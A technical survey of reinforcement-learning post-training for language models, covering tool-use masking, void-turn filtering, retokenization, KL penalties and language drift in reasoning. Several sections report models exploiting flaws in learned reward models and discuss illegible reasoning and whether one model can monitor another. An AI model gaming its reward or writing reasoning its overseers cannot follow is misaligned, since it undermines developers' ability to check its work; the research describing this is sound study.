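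$$J(q_{k+1})-J(q_k)=\big[J(q_{k+1})-J(p_{k+1})\big]+\big[J(p_{k+1})-J(p_k)\big]+\big[J(p_k)-J(q_k)\big]$$

Suppose the sampler solves 50% of the problems and the trainer's policy would solve 51%. An update raises the trainer to 54%, but the refreshed sampler solves only 49%. The three parts of the sampler's change are −5 points for its gap below the trainer after the update, +3 for the trainer's improvement, and +1 for the trainer's lead before the update. The update therefore improved the trainer but made the sampler one point worse.

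Their method has two steps. The first combines TIS with PPO's clip, which it applies only to the change since the last update. If the clip covered the full ratio, a token whose ratio was already 1.3 because of engine differences could get no gradient before training had changed anything. The second step copies the new weights into the sampler and checks whether the sampler gives good answers less probability than the trainer does, or bad answers more. If the gap is too wide, the software returns to the previous checkpoint. With FP8 sampling, the method improved the average score and stability of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B.

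The wrong-way updates in the VeXact experiments support the objection, and no correction to the ratio can prevent them. But the sampler used in training is not always the engine that serves users. A team may generate in FP8 to save time and release the model in BF16, and the trainer may then be closer to the released model than the sampler is. Training should improve the policy that will run after release, so teams should test checkpoints on the release engine and in the release number format.

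## Training with tools over many turns

A model that uses tools writes only part of its trajectory. It might write a short program, receive an error message, write a corrected program, read the output and then answer. Each piece the model writes before the software responds is a *turn*. The software adds search results, program output and error messages to the prefix, so the model must continue from text it would rarely have written itself. Training can still be on-policy, because the model samples all its own tokens from its current distribution, but the distribution of prefixes has shifted.

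*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) described this shift in models that run code while solving mathematics problems. The interpreter's output interrupts the model's usual reasoning, and the shift accumulates as the model makes more tool calls, raising the risk of collapse.

### Leaving tool output out of the loss

The probability of a trajectory with tools has two parts:

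$$\log P(\text{trajectory})=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{model}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\text{prefix})+\sum_{k}\log P_{\text{tool}}(o_k\mid\text{prefix})$$

Here $y_t$ are the model's tokens and $o_k$ the tool's outputs. Changing the model's weights doesn't change how a search engine responds to a given query, so the second sum has no gradient, and the policy gradient contains only terms for the model's own tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, therefore recommends training on the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and *masking* tool results and retrieved passages by giving them a loss weight of zero.

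Without a mask on tool output, the update treats that output as if the model had sampled it. Training on a successful trajectory teaches the model to imitate search results. Training on a failed one lowers the probability of text that was already unlikely under the model, where negative updates do the most damage.

*Search-R1* (2025) measured the effect of masking retrieved text out of the loss while training Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia as it answered questions. Accuracy averaged 43.1% over seven question sets with the mask and 34.3% without it. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the search engine with a simulated one, found a smaller difference for Llama 3.2 3B, with 36.1% accuracy with the mask and 34.5% without it. Training reward also dropped substantially without the mask.

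The rule applies to the policy gradient. Predicting tool output can still be useful as a separate task, as Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, found when they removed the mask during SFT only. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal sessions, in which about 45% of the tokens were terminal output, and then ran ordinary GRPO with the output masked. The table gives the share of 89 terminal tasks solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16:

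| Model and number of attempts | Output masked in SFT | Output included in SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1 attempt | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, 16 attempts | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1 attempt | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 attempts | 23.6% | 27.0% |

The 4B model's gain over 16 attempts is within the sampling error, and the 8B model lost some accuracy on single attempts. The 4B model improved more clearly on code-editing tasks that neither stage had covered, from 9.7% to 13.9%. Zhang and colleagues found that SFT on the actions alone made the model worse than the base model at predicting what a command would do. Training the model to predict output in a separate stage before SFT on the actions brought little of the benefit.

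*ECHO* (2026) adds a prediction loss on terminal output during GRPO. This loss does not use the advantage, so a failed trajectory never lowers the output's probability. Some output, such as a random file name, is impossible to predict, so *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) replaces the usual $-\log p$ with $1-p$. This shrinks the gradient on the correct token's score from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, the same weight CHORD gives to an expert's tokens, so unpredictable tokens have little influence.

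### Token probabilities fall from turn to turn

Masking keeps tool output out of the gradient, but the output remains in the prefix. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Training was smooth with a single turn, but with several turns the gradient norm spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed, even though the tool output was masked.

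In a plot of token probabilities for one multi-turn trajectory, the model gave extremely low probabilities to some tokens in the interpreter's output in the early turns. The model's own tokens had high probabilities in the first turn, but stretches of unlikely tokens appeared in the second and third, and the fourth was nonsense. Each unlikely token became part of the prefix for the next token, so the model moved further from familiar text even between tool calls. This trajectory illustrates the process, but one example isn't enough to tell how common it is.

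To connect rare tokens with large gradients, Xue and colleagues calculated the size of the gradient with respect to the scores $z_t$ before the softmax. For a drawn token $c$ that the clip does not block, it is

$$\|\nabla_{z_t}J\|=\frac{1}{N}\;\rho_t\;|A|\;\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of model-written tokens in the trajectory, $\rho_t$ the importance ratio, $A$ the advantage and $P$ the model's distribution at that position. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The square root is 0.014 if the model draws the first and 1.40 if it draws the second, a hundredfold difference. If 100 tokens each had a probability of 0.01, it would be 0.995 for any of them. The largest gradients therefore come from an unlikely token at a position where the model strongly favoured another.

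But the square root can't exceed about 1.41, so rare tokens alone can't make the gradient explode. A gradient explosion requires a large ratio, and PPO's clip doesn't limit the ratio when the advantage is negative and the token has become more likely. A token sampled at a probability of 0.0001 has a ratio of 20 once its probability reaches 0.002. The SimpleTIR runs made four updates per batch, so the ratios could move away from 1.

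*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose authors overlap with SimpleTIR's, attributed the four failed runs at ByteDance to differences between the engines. Those runs also used tools over several turns. The two explanations fit together, since tool output makes the model's tokens less likely and the engines differ most on unlikely tokens.

### Dropping trajectories with a void turn

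SimpleTIR filters out every trajectory that contains a *void turn*. In a void turn, the model produces neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, for example because it stops in the middle of the code or repeats itself. Removing the whole trajectory from the loss blocks the gradients from its unlikely tokens and avoids penalising sound early turns for a later failure.

Xue and colleagues compared the filter with several alternatives:

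| Training with several turns | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Mask the least likely tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Mask the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the trajectory in the loss | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Drop every trajectory with a void turn | 50.5% | 88.4% |

A model trained without tools scored 22.1% on AIME 2024, so the interpreter brought no benefit without the filter. The scores for the unstable alternatives are their best within 1,000 updates, so a late collapse doesn't fully explain the gap. The filtered run may have had an advantage because its limits on length and turns rose during training, but extra turns made little difference on AIME 2024.

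The results are stronger evidence that the filter works than that the explanation is right. If large gradients from rare tokens were the whole problem, masking those tokens should have recovered much of the lost performance. Xue and colleagues respond that the thresholds are hard to tune and that masking tokens doesn't remove the unfair penalties on early turns.

The main alternative is SFT on tool use before RL. ReTool, a 32-billion-parameter model trained that way, scored 67.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 59.9% for SimpleTIR's 32B model. ReTool also started from a model specialised in mathematics, so SFT may not account for the whole difference. SimpleTIR fixed an earlier error in 38.0% of its correct answers, compared with 25.8% for ReTool.

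*RTPO* (2026) objects that the filter discards a non-trivial share of the trajectories and that its definition of a void turn suits code execution but is hard to transfer to tasks such as web search. The filter is also likely to discard a larger share of long trajectories than short ones. If each turn has a 5% chance of being void, it keeps 90% of two-turn trajectories but only 60% of ten-turn ones. Hard problems that need many turns then contribute less to training, as they do under a strict limit on sample age. Counting the dropped trajectories for each problem would show whether this is happening.

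*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) uses a milder filter. It excludes from the loss any trajectory that ran out of tokens or turns, but still counts it as a failure when calculating the group's advantages. Suppose two of four attempts are right and the other two run out of turns. Ignoring the unfinished attempts entirely would leave only two equal rewards, so both right answers would have zero advantage. Counting them as failures gives each right answer an advantage of +1, so the model still learns from the problem.

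### Penalties on calls that worked

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) offers another explanation for the decline. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned mathematics with a code tool, its accuracy rose and then fell below that of a model without tools. It kept calling the tool about as often, but a growing share of the calls failed to run.

GRPO penalizes correct steps in a trajectory if the final answer is wrong, including programs that ran correctly. Suppose two right and two wrong trajectories have three turns each, with advantages of +1 and −1. If the right ones spend 40 tokens per turn on tool calls and the wrong ones 60, the advantages on those tokens add up to 240 − 360 = −120. Failed calls make this worse because the model tends to try again, which adds tool tokens to trajectories that often end wrong. Averaging the loss over all tokens in a batch also gives long trajectories more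 weight. Compared with weighting all trajectories equally, this turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

A negative total is not necessarily harmful, because on-policy a constant penalty on tokens inside a call would cancel on average, like any other baseline. Once the sampler and the trainer differ, the drift term pushes the trainer away from the sampler's calls, so the negative total probably compounds the effect of the mismatch instead of being a separate cause. The proposed remedy raises the advantages of tool-call tokens until their average is no longer negative, rewards whichever of using a tool or answering directly works better on each problem, and replays calls from successful trajectories. These changes raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B.

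### When tool calls shrink to nothing

RL can also break the format of a model's tool calls while leaving much of the underlying skill intact. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. They rewarded a trajectory only if it succeeded as a whole.

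The software recognises a tool call by *control tokens*, special tokens that mark where a call or a turn begins and ends. At first, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. As training continued, stray control tokens appeared in its replies. Eventually, nearly all its outputs were just the token that opens a tool call and the one that ends the turn, with no tool name or arguments between them. *SynPlanResearch-R1* likewise reports that Qwen3-4B often collapsed into malformed calls after about 40 RL steps.

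The table shows average accuracy at the final checkpoint:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 0% | 1.5% |
| SFT on BFCL tasks, then GRPO | 17.3% | 0% |
| SFT on another tool-use data set, then GRPO | 17.3% | 0% |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| The same, with written analyses of the model's attempts | 25.8% | 19.5% |

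For Qwen2.5, SFT before RL prevented the collapse, although most of the gain came from SFT. For a time, Qwen3 performed much better after SFT than with RL alone, but then it collapsed too. Hao and colleagues blame a mismatch between the SFT and RL formats. Qwen3's prompt format includes an empty reasoning block when its reasoning mode is off. The RL prompts contained this block but the SFT examples did not, so RL began from prefixes that SFT had not covered. The software also removed the block before computing the gradient. If the block was missing from the trainer's prefix too, the sampler and the trainer were scoring the same tokens in different contexts.

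A test on a second benchmark, ACEBench, supports the claim that the collapse affects format more than skill. The collapsed Qwen2.5 model scored zero with the tool-call format used in training, but 24.8% with ACEBench's own format, close to the untrained model's 26.0%. After SFT alone, the model scored 24.1% with the training format and zero with ACEBench's. No version of the model solved any multi-turn tasks with ACEBench's format, so the test shows only that the collapsed model could still make simpler calls.

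Adding correct solutions to the RL batches didn't help. When one of every eight trajectories was a reference solution, Qwen2.5 finished at 1.5% and Qwen3 at zero. Alternating RL with SFT was more reliable, probably because it keeps text the model didn't generate out of the policy gradient. These experiments show how the outputs degenerated, but not why RL began to favour the control tokens.

### Passing token numbers instead of text

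To run a tool, the software must convert the model's tokens into text and find the tool call. Many systems then store the text and convert it back into tokens for the next turn or for the trainer. This can change the trajectory, because several token sequences can decode to the same text.

In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), the model writes "Hello" as two tokens, "Hel" and "lo", but the tokeniser turns the text back into the single token "Hello". Suppose the model's probabilities were as follows:

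| | Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| What the sampler wrote | "Hel", then "lo" | 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 |
| What the trainer receives | "Hello" | 0.60 |

If the answer was right, the update raises the probability of "Hello", a token the model never sampled. All later tokens also follow a different prefix. Per-token importance ratios can't correct this because the two sequences no longer match token for token, as vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains.

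Other conversions change the text itself. The software may parse a tool call and write it out again with extra spaces, or correct a formatting error, so the model never learns from its mistake. The *chat template*, which arranges messages into a prompt, can also delete text. LMSYS points out that the default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove the model's reasoning from before the latest user message. Some agent programs send terminal output as a user message, so these templates delete the reasoning that led to the command.

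Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much an update changes when the tokens change but the text doesn't. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch would have. Real re-tokenisation was much rarer, changing at most 5.2% of trajectories and 0.08% of tokens.

They also trained on a fixed set of answers with a tenth of the tokens split. The runs with the original tokens ended with higher scores in 14 of 18 pairs, by 1.6 points on average, but the 95% interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8. Re-tokenisation alone is therefore plausibly harmful at realistic rates, but this is unproven. *AT²PO* (2026) traced instability in a Qwen3-4B search agent mainly to re-tokenisation, and training with the original tokens fixed it. That system also parsed tool calls from text, so changes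 in formatting may have contributed.

The remedy takes little enough effort to use in any case. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reduces it to one rule, which is never to re-encode decoded tokens. The system keeps a running list of the sampled token IDs, uses the decoded text only to run the tool, then tokenizes only the tool's new output and appends it to the list. It can record the loss mask at the same time, because the source of each piece is known. *ProRL Agent* (2026) passes the sampler's log-probabilities along with the token IDs, and *Miles v0.1* also keeps the expert choices, which would be useless for replay if the tokens had changed.

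The method works only if adding a tool result leaves the earlier part of the prompt unchanged. Hugging Face tested the templates of 19 model families, and only Qwen3's failed, because it drops an empty reasoning block. Changing one line of the template fixed the problem.

Some agents deliberately rewrite their history, for example by replacing dozens of old turns with a summary when the context is nearly full. The model then continues from a prefix that no longer contains those turns. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite as a prompt and training only on what follows. This may leave a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands. Alternatively, the trainer can treat each model call as a separate sample with the exact prompt the model received. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) notes that this is correct for every token but repeatedly processes the shared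 history. For a software task with 30 to 50 turns, LMSYS estimates that joining the turns into one sample takes about a tenth of the compute that separate samples do. Separate samples therefore make most sense for trajectories whose history has changed.

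## Limiting how far the outputs move from the starting model

The usual way to keep the trained model near the starting model is to penalize its KL divergence from the starting model, as the original GRPO objective does. Importance weights, masks and age limits only address the gap between the trainer and the sampler. Both can still move away from the starting model, because the sampler keeps receiving the trainer's weights.

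### The policy that a KL penalty aims at

Write $\pi$ for the policy under training, $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Both terms are averages over answers that the policy writes, so they fit under one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[R-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big]=-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0\,e^{R/\beta}}\Big]$$

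The product $\pi_0\,e^{R/\beta}$ is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives a distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the starting model's probabilities multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to 1. OAPL uses the same formula with the sampler in place of the starting model.

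Suppose a good answer starts at probability 0.1 and has reward 1, while the only other answer has reward 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the good answer's probability is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.39, and the other's by 1. The products are 0.739 and 0.9, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the good answer a probability of 0.45. With $\beta=0.1$, the good answer's multiplier is about 22,000 and its probability rises above 0.999.

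The formula also doesn't change the relative odds of equally rewarded answers. Suppose the starting model writes a right answer in plain English 9% of the time and in a mix of two languages 1% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, these shares rise to 41% and 4.5%, but their ratio is still nine to one. Without a penalty, every split between the two styles earns the same reward, so chance or a slight difference in accuracy can change the split a lot.

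*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, whereas GRPO adds an estimate of the divergence to the loss. PPO's penalty accumulates over the answer, so it can discourage long answers. If the penalty's log-ratio averages 0.01 per token and $\beta$ is 0.01, the penalty totals 0.1 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 1.0 for one of 10,000 tokens, which would cancel a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

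### Why learned rewards need a limit

Developers adopted the penalty for RL from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The scores are reliable only for text similar to what people compared. As the policy moves away from such text, it finds answers that the reward model overrates. The textbook chapter *Regularization* describes the resulting answers: repeated text, switches between languages, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in an extremely wrong answer.

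Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

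The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the gold score under RL followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.3, the peak would come at a KL divergence of about 106, and by about 790 the whole gain would be gone. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. More comparisons helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as the one with 1.2 billion.

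A divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the starting model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is only 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. RL moved much further from the starting model to reach the same gold score, because some of its movement is unrelated to the reward.

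When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A run with a penalty followed the same curve but stopped sooner, with much the same effect as ending training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings, but it makes stopping at the right time a serious alternative to a penalty.

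### How much movement the data can support

Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula above fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, which such training often exploits, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

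Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data arises because $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of $2M$ draws from a normal distribution lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the mean. The comparisons give no information about other answers, because rewards in this model are independent across answers.

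The useful amount of movement therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. With $p=1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the logarithm from 7.6 to 14.5 and the upper limit on the gain by 38%. Moving further than the data supports risks over-optimisation, and moving less misses some of the possible gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The tests used best-of-$n$ sampling and direct reweighting of the starting policy, which need much less divergence than RL to achieve the same improvement in reward. A team can use the rule to judge how much further a larger data set will let the policy move, but can't use it to calculate the limit for an RL run.

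### Why checkable rewards changed the practice

A program that compares a final number with the correct one works as well on strange text as on ordinary text, so the main reason for the penalty disappears if the check is sound. A check can be unsound, though, because code can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong. Even with a sound check, the penalty requires a copy of the starting model to compute a probability for every token, and it discourages the long reasoning that the training is meant to produce.

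Many runs with checkable rewards therefore drop the KL penalty. DAPO has none, and neither does the RL recipe for Olmo 3. When DeepSeek trained V3.2, it varied the penalty's strength by subject and found that a weak penalty or none could improve results in mathematics.

DeepSeek used a weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, to train its earlier model R1-Zero, which learned to reason by RL alone from a base model. At that strength, a divergence of 100 over a whole answer lowers the reward by 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, because a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps.

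Each replacement of the reference model lets the policy move by the full amount again. In the worked example with $\beta=0.5$, the good answer's target probability is 0.45 under the first reference model, 0.86 under the second and 0.98 under the third. Three rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the penalty. A penalty with a moving reference therefore slows the policy down but doesn't limit how far it moves in total.

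Learned reward models still call for caution, even in the same pipeline. DeepSeek kept them out of its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit their flaws during large-scale RL. It needed them in the final stage of R1 to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, but used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. With more steps, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Gao and colleagues had measured the same divergence between proxy and true quality.

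Teams with checkable rewards usually start with little or no penalty on distance from the starting model, while teams with a learned reward either keep the penalty or train briefly. That distance also affects what the model forgets, which is another reason to monitor it.

### When the reasoning changes language

A checker usually checks only the final answer, so the reasoning can take any form that leads to the right result. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Despite the weak KL penalty, its reasoning became hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, the two main languages of its pre-training data.

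For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. Reasoning with a fifth of its words in another language gets 0.8 instead of 1. DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1-style examples. The model mixed languages more and more as training continued without the reward. Adding the reward kept the language consistent, left accuracy on mathematics about the same, and slightly lowered accuracy on programming.

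The cost can be much higher in a language that the model knows less well. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained small models on translations of GSM8K with GRPO. Llama 3.2 3B, given Ukrainian problems, soon reasoned almost entirely in English:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian words, GSM8K | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 82.9% | 35.6% |
| GRPO | 70.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% |
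| GRPO, sampling temperature 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| GRPO, top-p 0.8 | 64.2% | 81.9% | 35.8% |
| GRPO on four languages | 63.5% | 79.6% | 33.2% |

The lower temperature and top-p settings made unlikely tokens rarer, so the model seldom produced English. This kept the reasoning in Ukrainian but lowered scores by 5 to 7 points on GSM8K and 10 to 12 on MATH-500, where almost none of the improvement remained. A reward for Ukrainian words also prevented the switch to English and reduced the improvement.

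GRPO's advantages explain why the switch to English keeps growing once it starts. Suppose half the answers in a group are in English and half in Ukrainian, and 70% of the English answers are right but only 50% of the Ukrainian ones. The mean reward is 0.6, so English answers average 0.1 above it and Ukrainian answers 0.1 below, and each update makes English more common. Harder problems can widen the accuracy gap between languages. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained in Korean on GSM8K alone, still wrote 94% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps, but only 14.5% when the training set also included harder problems.

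A model can also score higher while mostly keeping to the original language. In Thai, the same Llama model improved from 58.3% to 74.6% while its share of Thai words fell only from 94% to 84%, and in Chinese and Japanese it hardly changed language. How much keeping to a language reduces performance probably depends on how much worse the model reasons in it. DeepSeek's model had two strong languages, which would explain why language consistency reduced its performance so little.

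### Illegible reasoning and a faulty server

Anyone who knows English can still follow a Ukrainian problem solved in English, but a more worrying possibility is reasoning that nobody can follow. Jose (2025) reported that reasoning models sometimes write apparent nonsense within otherwise valid reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, who summarise the study, removing the illegible parts lowered performance considerably, which suggested that the models were using them.

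Part of that evidence has since failed. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note whose title abbreviates "chain of thought", repeated the test of DeepSeek-R1 with Jose's own code. The test used 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, with three answers to each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was. The note's author changed only the company that ran the model:

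| | Original provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers scoring 7 or more for illegibility | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both providers apparently ran the model in FP8, so number format alone does not explain the gap. On the questions where the original reasoning was least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second provider's. Most of R1's gibberish therefore came from a badly configured inference engine and had little to do with what RL taught the model.

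Jose accepted the criticism and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still thinks illegible reasoning may help a model somewhat, even if clear reasoning would help more. The new run can't show whether illegible reasoning helps, because it compares two complete sets of answers and never removes the illegible parts from the first.

Some models do seem to write strangely even without a faulty third-party server. According to the note, R1's reasoning normally stays fluent to the end, but the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 on the same kind of question soon becomes bizarre. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an equally hard-to-interpret fragment of GPT-5's reasoning from a test by the evaluator METR. OpenAI runs both o3 and GPT-5 itself. Outsiders know little about how OpenAI trained them, however, so these examples don't show what causes the strange writing.

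### Three theorems about language drift

Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, from October 2026, examines whether RL with checkable rewards could by itself produce unreadable text. Their measure of drift, $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{model})$, covers the reasoning and the answer together. It averages over what people would write, whereas the KL penalty averages over what the model writes.

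The theorems apply to text-only models that receive a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 for any other. They assume that the vocabulary and the lengths of texts are finite, and that for every prompt the RL data favours some answers over others. They also assume that every possible text has a probability above zero under human language, the training data and every model. A softmax guarantees this for a language model, but top-p sampling does not.

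In this theory, an RL run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and an SFT run is any sequence of models whose average loss on the data never rises. Neither definition refers to gradients or step sizes.

The first theorem is that drift under RL has no upper limit. The proof uses a second model that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write for the prompt, followed by the right answer. Mixing a growing share of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, but it increases the drift without limit. The reward therefore does not rule out unlimited drift, though a real optimiser need not drift this way. The starting model would hardly ever sample that reasoning, so RL would have little chance to reward it.

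By the second theorem, drift under SFT does have a finite limit, because the distance from human language to the SFT data is fixed and the falling loss keeps the model from moving away from the data. But the limit may be enormous, because it includes the largest ratio, over all possible texts, between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the data. Like the importance weight of a whole answer, this ratio is a product of per-token ratios. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular SFT run can drift further than a particular RL run.

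The third theorem is that loosening any limit on drift raises the maximum reward. The perfect policy always gives the right answer, so it assigns zero probability to every wrong answer. Its drift is infinite because people sometimes give those wrong answers. Any policy with finite drift can therefore earn a little more reward by moving towards the perfect policy.

### Three small models on school mathematics

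These theorems leave open how much drift happens in practice. Sullivan and Koller expect it when the base model can't already do the task, because RL must then find new behaviour, and new ways of writing can come along with it. (How often RL creates abilities at all is a question in its own right.)

They trained three small base models on GSM8K, once with DAPO and once with SFT on the data set's worked solutions. After searching for good settings, they ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds and evaluated the best checkpoint from each run. They also picked checkpoints from the more accurate method that matched the other method's accuracy, so that a difference in accuracy would not distort the comparison.

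Human language has no known probability distribution, so they measured legibility instead of drift. They cut each piece of reasoning at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 90%, and asked three small chat models to guess the writer's answer from the fragment. These readers did not see the question, and a guess counted as correct if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model and training method. The legibility figures below are the area between the RL and SFT curves, and a negative number means the RL model's reasoning was harder to follow.

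| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, first of several answers right | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Base model, last or only answer right | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after RL | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to chat models, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to sibling runs, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
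| The same at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

RL made the outputs of Llama and Gemma harder to follow than SFT did, but not those of Qwen. The first two rows suggest that this is because Qwen had less to learn. The base models did not stop after answering but went on to invent and answer further questions, and the software graded only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was right in 41% of cases, and its last or only answer in another 20%, so it could already solve about 61% of the problems before training. About two-thirds of its gain from RL came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve only 8% and 3% at the start.

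In the sibling test, RL runs of Llama and Gemma had more trouble reading one another's outputs than SFT runs did, although the runs differed only in random seed. Each RL run seems to have developed its own patterns. If this also holds for large models, a second model trained on the same tasks might not be a good monitor for the first.

Sullivan and Koller checked that the models relied on their reasoning by replacing it with reasoning of similar length from another problem. The probability the model gave its original answer dropped in every run, although by only 0.05 in one of Gemma's SFT runs.

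The drift was mild. One RL-trained Llama wrote that Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, "which is 2 - 25 = 23". Another solution treated the $100 price of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. Both contain an error in meaning but are readable English, unlike the fragments attributed to GPT-5.

The comparison also has no neutral baseline. SFT trained the models on worked solutions written for people, so it may have made their reasoning clearer than the base model's. The scores would be negative even if RL had changed nothing and SFT had improved legibility. Scoring the base models' own reasoning would separate the effects of SFT and RL. The link with unfamiliar tasks rests on three models and one data set, and Qwen differs from the other models in more than its initial skill. Its successful RL runs may simply have produced more orderly solutions.

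### Does limiting drift have to cost reward?

Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third theorem that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up performance. The theorem supports a much weaker claim, because it doesn't quantify the loss in performance.

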